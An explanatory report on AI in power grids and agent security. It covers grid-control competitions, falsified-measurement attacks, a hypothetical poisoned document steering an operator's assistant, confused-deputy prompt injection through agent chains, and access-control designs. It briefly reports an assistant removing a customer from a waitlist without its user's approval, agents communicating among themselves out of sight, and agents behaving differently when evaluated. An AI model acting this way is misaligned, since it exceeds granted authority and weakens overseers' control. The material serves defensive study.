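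On 14 August 2003, shortly after 2:14 p.m., a software bug stopped the alarms at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, without alerting the operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and tripped. The regional coordinator's computer model of the grid was also out of action for much of the afternoon. Just before 4:06, a relay disconnected a fourth major line because of its heavy load, and by 4:13 the cascade had cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The operators could have prevented the collapse in the hour before the fourth line tripped, but they could do very little in the roughly seven minutes after it.

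### Where AI is in use

Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. These forecasts affect the grid indirectly, through the plans that people and conventional software make from them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies list other uses of AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They say predictive models are typically used close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the control network. Some vendors' devices now include models that predict changes in grid frequency. The agencies also list using AI to make recommendations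 to operators, but their list mixes established uses with potential ones.

Much of the work on AI that advises control-room operators is still at the research stage. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, describe an assistant that recommends a response to an overloaded line and gives the response's predicted effect and a confidence level. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another solution. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators also need to be able to audit the recommendations in such high-stakes use.

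Learned controllers go further and choose the switching actions themselves. The tests described below all took place in simulation. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) report that people still change the layout of real grids by hand, based on what has worked before. The group includes staff from French, British and German grid operators.

### The 2020 competition

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, developed a simulator for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors submit software that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded too long, and the run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

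*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2020 competition. In one of its two tracks, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Each controller had to operate one region of a standard 118-substation test grid through 24 separate weeks. It scored 0 for a week if it lasted only as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 if it completed the week. It could earn another 20 points by cutting costs, but none did.

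The winner, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59.26 points, and the runner-up averaged 46.89. There were nine weeks that no controller completed, so the winner completed at most 15 of the 24. Completing 15 would give an average of 50 points, and the winner earned the rest by delaying blackouts in weeks that it failed. The organisers judged that better switching alone might have been enough to complete four of the nine weeks. Three others would also have needed changes in generation, and the last two looked nearly impossible to complete with the measures the competition allowed.

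In one of those last two weeks, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line at 6 a.m. while demand was rising. Over the next four hours, Baidu's controller made 20 changes, some in coordinated sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman, because people struggle to analyse combinations of more than three changes. The controller then failed after another attack, which they think a person could probably have handled. This view is hard to reconcile with their judgement that the week was nearly impossible, and they report no test of a human operator on it.

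Training against attacks made a large difference. A controller trained without an opponent scored 58 in an earlier competition that had no attacks and 19 in the later one that did. Baidu's winning controller, which had trained against an opponent, scored higher in both competitions, with 71 and 61 respectively.

The opponent was fairly mild. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that the next competition again allowed attacks on only one line at a time, each lasting two to eight hours, because a more aggressive opponent could make the game unrealistic. This limit is reasonable for storms and equipment faults, but an intruder in a control network might disconnect several lines at once.

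### Larger grids and newer controllers

Some later results look much better, but mainly on small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. The table compares their results with those of Marchesini and colleagues, who tested widely used learning algorithms combined with simple operating rules. Survival is the average share of the test period that the simulated grid ran before failing.

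| Controller | Substations | Attacks on lines | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing (Zetto and colleagues) | 14 | No | 10.5% of four weeks |
| Basic learning algorithm (Zetto and colleagues) | 14 | No | 1.1% of four weeks |
| Learning with look-ahead (Zetto and colleagues) | 14 | No | 98.4% of four weeks |
| Best standard algorithm (Marchesini and colleagues) | 14 | No | 99% of a month |
| Best standard algorithm (Marchesini and colleagues) | 36 | Yes | 29% of a month |
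| Best standard algorithm (Marchesini and colleagues) | 118 | No | 19% of a month |
| Best standard algorithm (Marchesini and colleagues) | 118, with batteries | Yes | 28% of a month |

A badly trained controller can be much worse than none. The basic algorithm kept the grid running for about seven hours, compared with almost three days with no intervention.

Size seems to be a bigger obstacle than attacks, since the standard algorithms did badly on the 118-substation grid even without an opponent. One reason is the number of choices, which grows from 405 switching actions on the 14-substation grid to more than 65,000 configurations for some single substations in the larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours, so longer training might improve the results. But real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning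 with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports that its newer method still trails specialised methods on a 118-substation grid.

Better information about the grid's physics can improve an AI controller's performance. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), the best controller completed 96.7% of test runs not used in training. A weaker one improved from 86.7% to 92.4% when it also received line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a lost line's power that each other line would pick up (the 60% and 40% in the three-line example).

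It is less clear how much of the success comes from learning. The top ten entries in each track of the 2020 competition all simulated each action before taking it. In the track without attacks, a program that used no machine learning came second by simulating actions from a fixed list of 200. Zetto and colleagues found that look-ahead worked well without a learned model to guide it, and suggest that search and knowledge of physics may matter more than learning. A grid operator might therefore get much of the benefit from fast simulation, which is easier to check than a neural network.

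*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) shows that reconnecting power lines after an attack can expose a grid to more attacks. In its simulated grid of 118 substations, an opponent could attack 22 lines in three regions. A controller that only reconnected lines completed fewer simulated weeks than one that did nothing. It faced 3,513 attacks instead of 1,226, because reconnecting a line allowed the opponent to attack that region again. The simulator's rules partly explain this result, but a real attacker who still had access could also wait for operators to restore a line and then disconnect it again.

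### False measurements

In those tests, the controllers received accurate information about the grid. Tjhay and colleagues instead altered the measurements that a learned controller received, but left the simulated grid unchanged. They tested the controller on the 14-substation grid in 35 runs of up to four weeks.

When each step had a 20% chance of introducing a new random error, such as a missing reading, the controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as usual. It kept the grid running for more than 90% as long as usual when an attacker changed readings by up to 10% at every step, but for less than 30% as long when the attacker was itself a learning program that chose when and how to interfere.

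The learning attacker could make small changes to readings or replace them with zero or a very large number. A simple plausibility check might catch the replacements, so the result probably overstates the danger to a well-protected control room. Small changes are harder to catch. The researchers limited these to 10% because earlier work had found that standard checks on grid data miss errors up to that size.

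Simulating each action before taking it offers less protection if the simulator uses the same false measurements as the controller, because the simulation can then show a harmful action to be safe. This would be a common-mode failure. Giving the simulator a separate set of sensors would make the check much stronger.

### A corrupted document in the control room

An attacker could also influence the people who run the grid by changing the documents that their AI assistant reads. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses this hypothetical scenario to explain five dimensions of risk.

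A grid operator buys an AI assistant that searches manuals, incident records, notes on the grid's layout and advice from vendors. An attacker uses AI to write a plausible but dangerous instruction aimed at this operator. The review calls the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders *capability emergence*. The attacker plants the instruction in a vendor's document library, an *infiltration pathway* that doesn't require breaking into the control network.

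Later, line A trips on the three-line grid described above, leaving B overloaded, and the staff ask the assistant what to do. The assistant finds the false instruction and recommends disconnecting C to test its relay. That would move C's 420 megawatts to B, which would then carry all 1,000 megawatts and soon fail. The advice looks like normal procedure, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. *Control authority* concerns who actually makes such a decision. The operator has the power to refuse but may have no practical way to judge the advice.

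The loss of the lines strains neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same false information (*cross-system propagation*). The staff then need *response capacity*, the ability to work out whether the fault lies in the grid, the assistant or the document, and whether they or the vendor should fix it.

Conventional labels such as prompt injection or data poisoning would cover how the false document got in, but not why it led to a blackout. The five dimensions connect the document to the decision and its consequences, but they are less useful for estimating how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose it has four steps, each with a one in ten chance: the document gets into the library, the assistant retrieves it at the wrong moment, the operator accepts the advice, and no other safeguard blocks the action. If the steps are independent, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But an attacker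 can write the document for a particular emergency, when staff are most likely to hurry. If that raises the chances of retrieval and acceptance to one in two each, one attempt in 400 succeeds.

Part of the sequence happened at Amazon without an attacker, when an engineer acted on outdated information from an AI tool. The evidence for the later steps is thinner. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their review, 157 covered new capabilities but only 23 covered propagation between systems. They call the evidence on propagation sparse and note that these counts do not measure how often such events happen.

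Thapa and colleagues also argue that tests should measure the time from an unsafe AI action to its containment, as well as the detector's accuracy. In Marchesini and colleagues' simulator, a line can stay overloaded for two steps (ten minutes) before it disconnects. If staff take three minutes to check an alert, four to reach a supervisor and five to get approval, the line would disconnect before they could act, even with a perfect detector.

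### The official guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance on AI in all kinds of operational technology. They advise owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job, because AI usually makes a system more complex.

Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before they switch. Staff also need to practise working without AI, or they may lose the skills the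 fallback requires.

The agencies prefer that the control network send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access back in. This would stop a compromised assistant from operating switches directly, but not the attack in Thapa and colleagues' scenario, because there the operator carries out the bad advice. Human review does not help if the reviewer cannot check the recommendation. CISA advises training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as separate sensors. For a switching action, a power-flow simulation that does not rely on the assistant's documents would show B's overload before anyone disconnected C.

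Owners should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. A monitor that checks the grid every five minutes makes 8,640 checks in 30 days. If 1% of its checks produce a false alarm and there is one real emergency, operators receive about 86 false alarms for each real one. They may learn to ignore the alarms and miss a real emergency, as operators did in 2003 when their alarm system failed.

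Some of this advice is hard to apply to a fast cascade. A person can approve a recommendation during the hour when lines fail one at a time, but probably not during the seven minutes of the collapse itself. Fast protection has to be automatic, and the guidance gives good reasons to keep language models out of it.

### Whether AI would stop a cascade or start one

The best evidence that AI could help comes from the slower stage. Baidu's controller found combinations of switches that people would struggle to work out in time, and look-ahead kept a small grid running for almost four weeks instead of three days. But a controller that decides every five minutes could act only once or twice during a collapse like the one in 2003. FirstEnergy's operators were also held back more by missing information than by not knowing what to do. An AI might have detected the lines that were out of service, but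 only if it read the grid's measurements directly instead of relying on the alarm software, as the operators did.

The evidence that AI could cause or widen a cascade also comes mostly from simulations and imagined cases. Darius and colleagues, for example, consider a future grid in which AI agents develop their own ways of communicating. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a package server, but nobody has shown what such communication would do to a power grid. The risks found in simulations are more specific. False data can make a good controller fail, a poor controller can do more harm than inaction, and success on a grid with 14 substations does not carry over to one with 118.

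For now, the evidence supports using AI to suggest actions that an independent simulation then checks, with the existing protection left in place, but not letting a learned controller act alone on a large grid. The simulators also leave out practical limits. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators can't connect every line to every part of a substation, and that engineers disagree about how often operators can use the switches without wearing them out.

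As a rough calculation, suppose a grid has a major cascade once every 20 years and an autonomous controller would prevent half of them, or one every 40 years. To prevent more cascades than it causes, the controller would have to cause fewer than one every 40 years. Baidu's controller made 299 substation changes over the 24 test weeks, or about 650 a year. At that rate, the limit is one cascade in about 26,000 changes. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller stays below this limit would take roughly 120 simulated years in which it causes no cascades.

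Such a test is feasible, since the organisers of the 2020 competition gave participants hundreds of years of simulated data for training. Including the rare faults that matter is harder. For example, a simulation would have included FirstEnergy's alarm failure only if someone had thought to add it.

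## Limiting how far a compromised agent can reach

Tests cannot cover every fault that might make an AI system misbehave, so operators also limit what an agent can do when something goes wrong. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, July 2026) describes how agents that help run a major cloud provider's network get permission to act. The system builds on segmentation, least privilege and zero trust, three older practices that are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because nobody knows an agent's next action in advance.

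### Three older practices

If 60 agents share one network, an intruder who takes over one of them can try to reach the other 59. If the operator segments the network into six groups of ten and blocks traffic between the groups, the intruder can reach only the other nine agents in the same group.

Engineers need to know which systems have to communicate before they can decide which traffic to allow. A payroll program contacts the same few servers every month, but an agent may pick a new tool or ask another agent for help halfway through a job. Engineers must either block connections that the agent turns out to need or allow so many that the systems are barely separated. The connections they allow can also carry malicious instructions, since agents send each other ordinary text.

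Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its work requires. Suppose an agent does 20 kinds of jobs, and each needs three permissions that the others don't. If the operator grants them all in advance, the agent always holds 60 permissions but uses only three for any one job. The operator could grant only the three that the current job needs, but then a person or program has to work out which job the agent is doing, and an attacker may be able to influence that decision.

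The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example of an agent that installs updates and can change files throughout a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Traditional networks tend to trust requests that come from inside them. Zero trust checks every request, wherever it comes from. This check can confirm that a request comes from a genuine agent, but not whose instructions the agent is following. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) cites EchoLeak, an exploit that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data using the victim's own permissions.

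Requests that are harmless individually can also do harm in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the records. Engineers can list the normal sequences for a program with fixed steps and reject everything else, but they can't write such a list for an agent that plans its own steps.

### The order of checks

Each agent in Malik and colleagues' system acts for a person. Its requests carry that person's login token, the agent's own identity and details of the current job, and the agent can do only what all three allow. Suppose an engineer may change any device in three data centres, the agent's role allows only reading, and the job covers ten of those devices. The agent can then only read those ten devices.

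The system makes six checks in order, and a failure at any point blocks the request:

1. **Identity:** the person's token and the agent's identity must be valid.
2. **Role:** the requester must belong to a group with access to the platform.
3. **Tool:** the role must have access to this tool.
4. **Function:** the role must have access to this function of the tool, such as reading a device's details.
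5. **Parameter:** the values in the request, such as the name of a network, must be allowed.
6. **Context:** the request must fit the current job, for example by falling within its time window.

An agent allowed to change settings on a test network would pass the first four checks but fail the fifth, the parameter check, if it named a live network instead. Parameter checks caused most of the denials during the deployment. Because they match text patterns, they can miss violations. For example, a rule that blocks names beginning with "prod-" would not block a live network called "production-west".

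### Approval for changes

The system requires stronger approval for riskier actions:

| Level | How long it lasts | Purpose | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard role | No limit | Reading data and diagnosing faults | Read |
| Temporary extra access | Up to eight hours | Changing configurations | Act only through a playbook |
| Multi-party approval | One operation | Changing live systems | Nothing, because it may not start the process |

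A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. An agent can diagnose a fault and pass the repair to a suitable playbook. If Amazon's Kiro had been limited to playbooks, it could have deleted a live environment only if somebody had written a playbook for doing so. But the agent still decides whether a repair is needed, so if it misreads a fault, it could have an approved playbook restart a healthy device at the busiest time of day.

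Malik and colleagues bar agents from starting multi-party approvals because they think a system that behaves unpredictably should never be able to authorise its own high-risk actions, however good its record. The rule is strict, since people would have to approve the action even if an agent started the process. It prevents an agent from sending approvers one persuasive but misleading request after another until they agree, but an agent could still mislead an engineer into starting the process.

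Malik and colleagues describe agents as read-only by default, but their table of permissions lets agents write to corporate tools and to telemetry, the data that shows how the network is performing. Agents still cannot change the core platform or network devices. However, an agent that corrupted telemetry could mislead the people and playbooks that rely on it.

### What eight months of use showed

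The provider used the system for eight months with more than 20 agents, 60 playbooks and 30 tools. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected. It wrongly denied 0.3% of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at the reported 450 agent operations a day. Elsewhere they report thousands of operations a day for agents and playbooks together. Each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so an agent that made 500 requests would wait 1.6 seconds in total.

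These results are good evidence that the checks can run on a live network with little delay, but weaker evidence that they stop attacks. The record of no unauthorised changes means that the system enforced its own rules, but it excludes any harmful changes that the rules allowed. Malik and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 attempts came from attackers, and they found that agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because they wrongly believe they have access. Even if all 47 had been independent attacks, a system that let 6% of attacks through would still have about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

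Malik and colleagues argue that the design protects against prompt injection, data leaks and endless loops. They match each threat to a control, but report no trial in which attackers tried to get past these controls.

The team that owns each tool writes the access rules for it. After this arrangement replaced a central one, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. A new rule takes effect less than 30 seconds after a reviewer approves it. This lets a team cut off an agent quickly, but a fast route for configuration changes also spread Cloudflare's faults. A bad access rule would at least affect only one tool.

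Another drawback of the design is that an agent can act only while the person it represents is logged in. This makes it less useful at night for the on-call work that Amazon's critics and others want agents to take over.

### One request through three agents

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of trust between agents that pass work to each other. Suppose an engineer asks agent A to fix a bug. A reads the bug reports and gives the coding to agent B, which asks agent C to update the code repository. The engineer has allowed A to read and write code in that repository, and A passes those two permissions to B, which passes them to C. C also works for other teams, and its own account can delete repositories.

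Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to delete the repository in a bug report that agent A reads. A can't delete anything, but it includes the instruction in its request to agent B, which forwards it to agent C. C's account has permission to delete the repository, so if the repository checks only that account, it allows the deletion. Security engineers call C a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it. The log would record a properly authorised action by C, which makes the attack harder to notice.

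A leaked credential can have the same effect. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful login token for GitHub, a platform where developers store code. During a handover, the token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then gets the second agent to delete a private repository or make it public.

To prevent the first attack, the repository has to check what each agent in the chain passed on. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, define C's delegated authority, D, as the most that C may do for this particular chain of requests. It can include only permissions granted at every step:

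D ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

where S₁ is what the engineer granted to A, S₂ is what A granted to B, and S₃ is what B granted to C. In this example, D contains only reading and writing, so the repository refuses the deletion.

Malik and colleagues' system limits an agent to the permissions of the person it acts for. This would also block the deletion, unless the engineer had permission to delete repositories, in which case another rule would have to stop it.

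### Withdrawing authority downstream

The limit D does not stop an attacker from using A to send malicious code to C, because C has permission to write. Khan and Syed's proposal, from November 2026, therefore separates D from E, the authority that C can use at the moment. In simplified notation,

E = D ∩ M ∩ P

where M is the set of actions allowed in the current mode of this branch of the work, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". P is the set of actions that the policy allows, given the latest security reports on C and the agents upstream of it.

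Suppose a monitor reports that A has read a malicious bug report. C's credentials remain valid, and D still includes both reading and writing. But the policy makes writing depend on A's condition, so E shrinks to reading only. The repository therefore refuses C's next write, even though C has done nothing wrong.

Warnings can also affect agents further up the chain. If C opens a malicious file, the system can put that branch into jail mode and recheck any of B's actions that depend on it. B's unrelated tasks and C's work for other teams continue. Cancelling C's credentials would stop all of C's work.

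Khan and Syed have specified the rules and worked through examples by hand, but have not built the system or measured how well it works. Their design depends on a separate monitor to detect that A is compromised, and it can't undo earlier actions. If C writes to the repository ten times a minute and the warning takes six minutes to arrive, up to 60 bad changes get through.

By default, the system refuses a request if a security report it needs is missing or out of date. Suppose a write needs reports on A, B and C, and each report is unavailable 1% of the time. If the reports fail independently, about 3% of legitimate writes will be refused, ten times the rate of wrongful denials in Malik and colleagues' system. With ten agents in the chain, nearly 10% would be refused. An attacker who could block the reports could stop the work altogether.

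### Advice from OWASP and governments

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance for software developers, released a list of the ten most serious risks for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 specialists. One entry, "Cascading Failures", covers faults or attacks that spread through connected agents and do more harm as each agent acts on them. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson by the security company Snyk, explains that the entry is about how a fault spreads. OWASP lists the original fault, such as a corrupted memory, under other entries.

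Snyk illustrates the entry with an invented company that uses four agents to manage its servers. An update to a data source makes servers that are 30% to 80% busy look 3% to 8% busy. A planning agent proposes shutting down capacity, and a policy for "low-risk" changes approves this without human review. A deployment agent carries out the shutdown. A security agent finds no broken rule, and a monitoring agent reports success because it sees fewer alerts, but the alerts have dropped because requests are failing before they reach the parts of the system that would raise one.

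Every agent in this example stays within its permissions, so the access checks described above might not have stopped the failure. The deployment agent treats the planning agent's permission to request the change as evidence that the change is right. A separate comparison with traffic measurements could have exposed the error.

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad access. This advice seems hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' use of agents on critical infrastructure, although the ban on changing network devices greatly reduces the risk.

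The agencies also want people to decide in advance which actions need human approval, so that an agent cannot exempt its own actions. For moderately risky actions, they suggest having several agents give approval. This adds little protection if the agents share a model or a source of information. On Microsoft's agent platform, three false witnesses controlled by one attacker were enough to convince some agents.

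### Separate credentials

If each agent has its own login, an intruder who takes over one agent does not automatically gain the access of the others. A shared credential removes that barrier, as it did on OpenAI's package server. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), an early draft of the OWASP entry, describes a hypothetical attacker who uses one shared account to reach a company's threat-detection, incident-response and compliance agents. These agents then help hide the attack instead of reporting it.

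The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire when a job ends. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but an attacker who controls the agent itself can wait for it to receive a new one.

Continuously issuing and checking credentials also creates a new dependency. The agencies recommend a central service that decides whether to allow each request. If that service fails and the system blocks requests by default, every agent stops at once, in a common-mode failure. Operators need an emergency route that doesn't depend on the service, like the ones Cloudflare built for its own tools.

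### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It lowers the reproduction number R by reducing contacts, and it gives staff more time to respond. In Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, the faulty program worked slowly enough for an engineer to stop it before it affected most customers. *AgentWorm*'s calculations suggest that a low enough limit can end an outbreak if operators keep cleaning infected agents.

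Malik and colleagues set a rate limit for each agent and tool, but this works less well against a group. If each agent may make ten requests a minute, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could together make 7,000. A limit on the total would restrain the group, but a few misbehaving agents could then use up the requests available to all agents.

Rate limits cause the most delay in emergencies, when agents have good reasons to work fast. If diagnosing an outage takes 300 queries and the limit is 20 a minute, the diagnosis takes at least 15 minutes. An operator could allow more queries during an incident while keeping a strict limit on changes.

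### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker automatically blocks an agent or service after too many errors or suspicious actions. Henderson and Nagpal propose putting these breakers between agents, where they would check each output and stop bad ones before the next agent acts on them.

Tests by Xie and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. Their message-checking program protected most tasks when it could block false claims, but almost none when it could only detect them. The program relied on an accurate knowledge base, which many companies lack.

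False stops can take up a lot of staff time because most messages are harmless. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages a day, ten of them dangerous. A breaker that catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly stops 1% of the others makes nine correct stops and about 100 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes to review each stop, the reviews take about 18 hours a day. Staff who cannot keep up may approve the messages without reading them.

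A breaker can also cause an outage. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, after which other defence agents isolate parts of the network and shut down services. A breaker that pauses a single agent does much less damage when it trips by mistake than one that can disconnect a region.

Snyk recommends stopping whenever an agent is uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that cuts costs, but riskier for one that runs equipment. Simulated power grids soon failed when their controllers did nothing. A breaker that stops an agent therefore needs to hand control to a safe alternative, such as conventional automation. It should also detect when signals disappear. In Snyk's example, a breaker that counted alerts would not have tripped, because the alerts had stopped.

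### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits how many systems a fault reaches at first, so fewer can spread it or fail together. The agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks with limited access, then increasing their independence in steps. Before its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare released a software update that made its bot detector flag legitimate visitors. Because the release was gradual, engineers could reverse it before it reached most data centres. The faulty file in November had no staged rollout and went to every machine.

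The main drawback of trials is that they must be long to reveal rare faults. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 operations, a trial of 1,000 operations has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 operations, which would take more than two months at the rate of 450 a day in Malik and colleagues' deployment. A trial may still miss problems that appear only under heavy load, as Microsoft's did before its November 2026 outage. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

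An operator can shorten the trial by starting with actions that are easy to reverse. An agent that only recommends changes may make the same mistakes as one that applies them itself, but a person has a chance to catch those mistakes before they affect the network.

### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier working version of a system, so a past fault stops causing new failures. Most of Cloudflare's traffic recovered in November 2025 once engineers had restored an old feature file. Agents are harder to restore because they may have stored records of what happened. In Snyk's example, turning the servers back on would not be enough, because the planning agent has recorded the shutdown as a success and will propose it again.

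Henderson and Nagpal recommend storing earlier versions of an agent's memory and recording where each entry came from. Operators can then remove false notes and any conclusions based on them. Without those records, they may have to delete everything the agent has learned since the fault. If an agent saves 200 notes a day and operators discover a fault after three days, that means deleting 600 notes, even if only a few are wrong.

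Rollback cannot reverse the effects of some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not undo the removal. The agencies recommend human approval before an agent does anything that is hard to reverse, which would take the user a few seconds for a gym booking.

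## Who may accept the risk: from system owner to government

Some risk remains even with human approval, rollback and the other safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to run the system anyway. US federal agencies have an unusually detailed scheme for that decision. Its main documents are older than today's AI agents, so it shows how well existing rules work for these agents.

### Three levels of decision

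NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) divides risk management among three levels. At the top, an organisation's leaders set its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. In the middle, the people in charge of a mission or business process, such as paying benefits, decide what information the process needs and how to protect it. At the bottom, the owners of information systems choose safeguards and run them day to day.

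Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to answer letters about benefits. Its leaders might decide that they can tolerate a day's delay in payments but not the release of medical records. The managers of the benefits process could then deny the agent access to medical records, and the system's owner would set the agent's permissions and monitor what it does.

Staff at each level follow four steps. They frame the risk by stating their assumptions and tolerance, assess how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, choose a response, and monitor the result. One possible response is to accept the risk. In one of NIST's examples, an organisation in the northeastern United States accepts the risk of earthquakes because major ones are rare there. An organisation may also accept a much larger risk for a pressing reason, such as sharing sensitive information with first responders to stop a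 terrorist attack. NIST sets no correct level of tolerance and concedes that the level depends heavily on senior leaders' personal attitudes.

### The authorising official

A system's authorising official decides whether it may run. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, revised in 2018, this official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk. The official receives the system's security plan, the assessors' reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, consults the agency's senior risk official, and authorises the system or refuses.

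The written decision records:

- whether the system may operate, and on what conditions
- when the authorisation expires, or how often the official must renew it
- which events would trigger an earlier review

The official reports the decision within the agency so that others can weigh it alongside the agency's other risks. A successor must review the file and sign again or set new conditions. The risk must also fall within the organisation's tolerance, so at least on paper, the limit doesn't depend on how cautious the official is.

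By this standard, on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could advise whether a run had to stop, but could not accept the risk of continuing it. Under Amazon's reported rule, senior engineers would have approved individual changes, whereas a federal official answers for the whole system.

### An approval with a date on it

An authorisation describes a system as it was when the assessors tested it. If the official approves a system for three years and its model changes every month, the model will have changed 36 times by the end, and the assessors will have tested only the first version. Some systems are updated far more often. Cloudflare's bot detector, for example, received about 105,000 new feature files a year.

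NIST provides for a review after a significant change, one that is likely to have a real effect on security or privacy. Its examples include a new operating system, new hardware and new types of information. A replacement model would probably count. A note that an agent saves in its memory looks like ordinary use, although it may change what the agent does later. NIST also warns that changes by outside providers can be difficult to detect, which is a problem for any agency that rents its model from another company.

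Small changes can add up without setting off a review. If an agency reviews a system only when an update raises its error rate by more than 10%, monthly updates that each raise the rate by 5% will never trigger a review, yet after two years the error rate will be 3.2 times as high. Slow poisoning exploited this weakness in the Abilene traffic detector. Comparing each version with the one the official approved, instead of with the previous version, would trigger a review at the second update.

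### Continuous authorisation

Agencies can replace the expiry date with ongoing authorisation. The official then relies on continuous monitoring, renews the acceptance at set intervals and reviews it immediately if a trigger event occurs. NIST requires a complete initial review first, and says the approach is impractical unless software does much of the monitoring. NIST published its *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* more than a decade ago, on an order from the White House budget office.

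In September 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, went further and replaced its risk framework, which officials had vowed for months to "blow up", according to MeriTalk. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases, which ExecutiveGov lists as design, build, test, onboard and operations, and ten principles that include automation and continuous monitoring. The department criticised the old framework for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. This criticism is only partly fair, because NIST's 2018 framework already let agencies drop the expiry date on a system's authorisation if they monitored the system well enough. Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025) says contractors may have to provide real-time monitoring data, although their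 existing certification scheme remains.

NIST has also been adapting its advice to AI. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which tailor its catalogue of security safeguards to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI. Both help an agency choose safeguards, but someone still has to accept the risk that remains.

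Continuous monitoring detects only what it is set up to measure, so a program that checks for missing patches would not notice that agents had started leaving messages for each other on a package server. The official's time is also limited. Reviewing fifty systems for half an hour each takes 25 hours a week. Nobody could personally accept a new version every five minutes, so for fast-changing systems the official has to accept a range of behaviour in advance.

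### Fifty acceptable risks

Continuous review of each system would still leave a second weakness. Fifty owners each want to run an AI tool that has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the officials approve all fifty. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

and the chance that all fifty fail is 0.01⁵⁰, which is negligible. But if every tool depends on one model that fails 1% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, all fifty have a 1% chance of failing in the same year.

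| Outcome in one year | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tool fails | 39% | 1% |
| More than three fail | 0.16% | 1% |
| All fifty fail | Negligible | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

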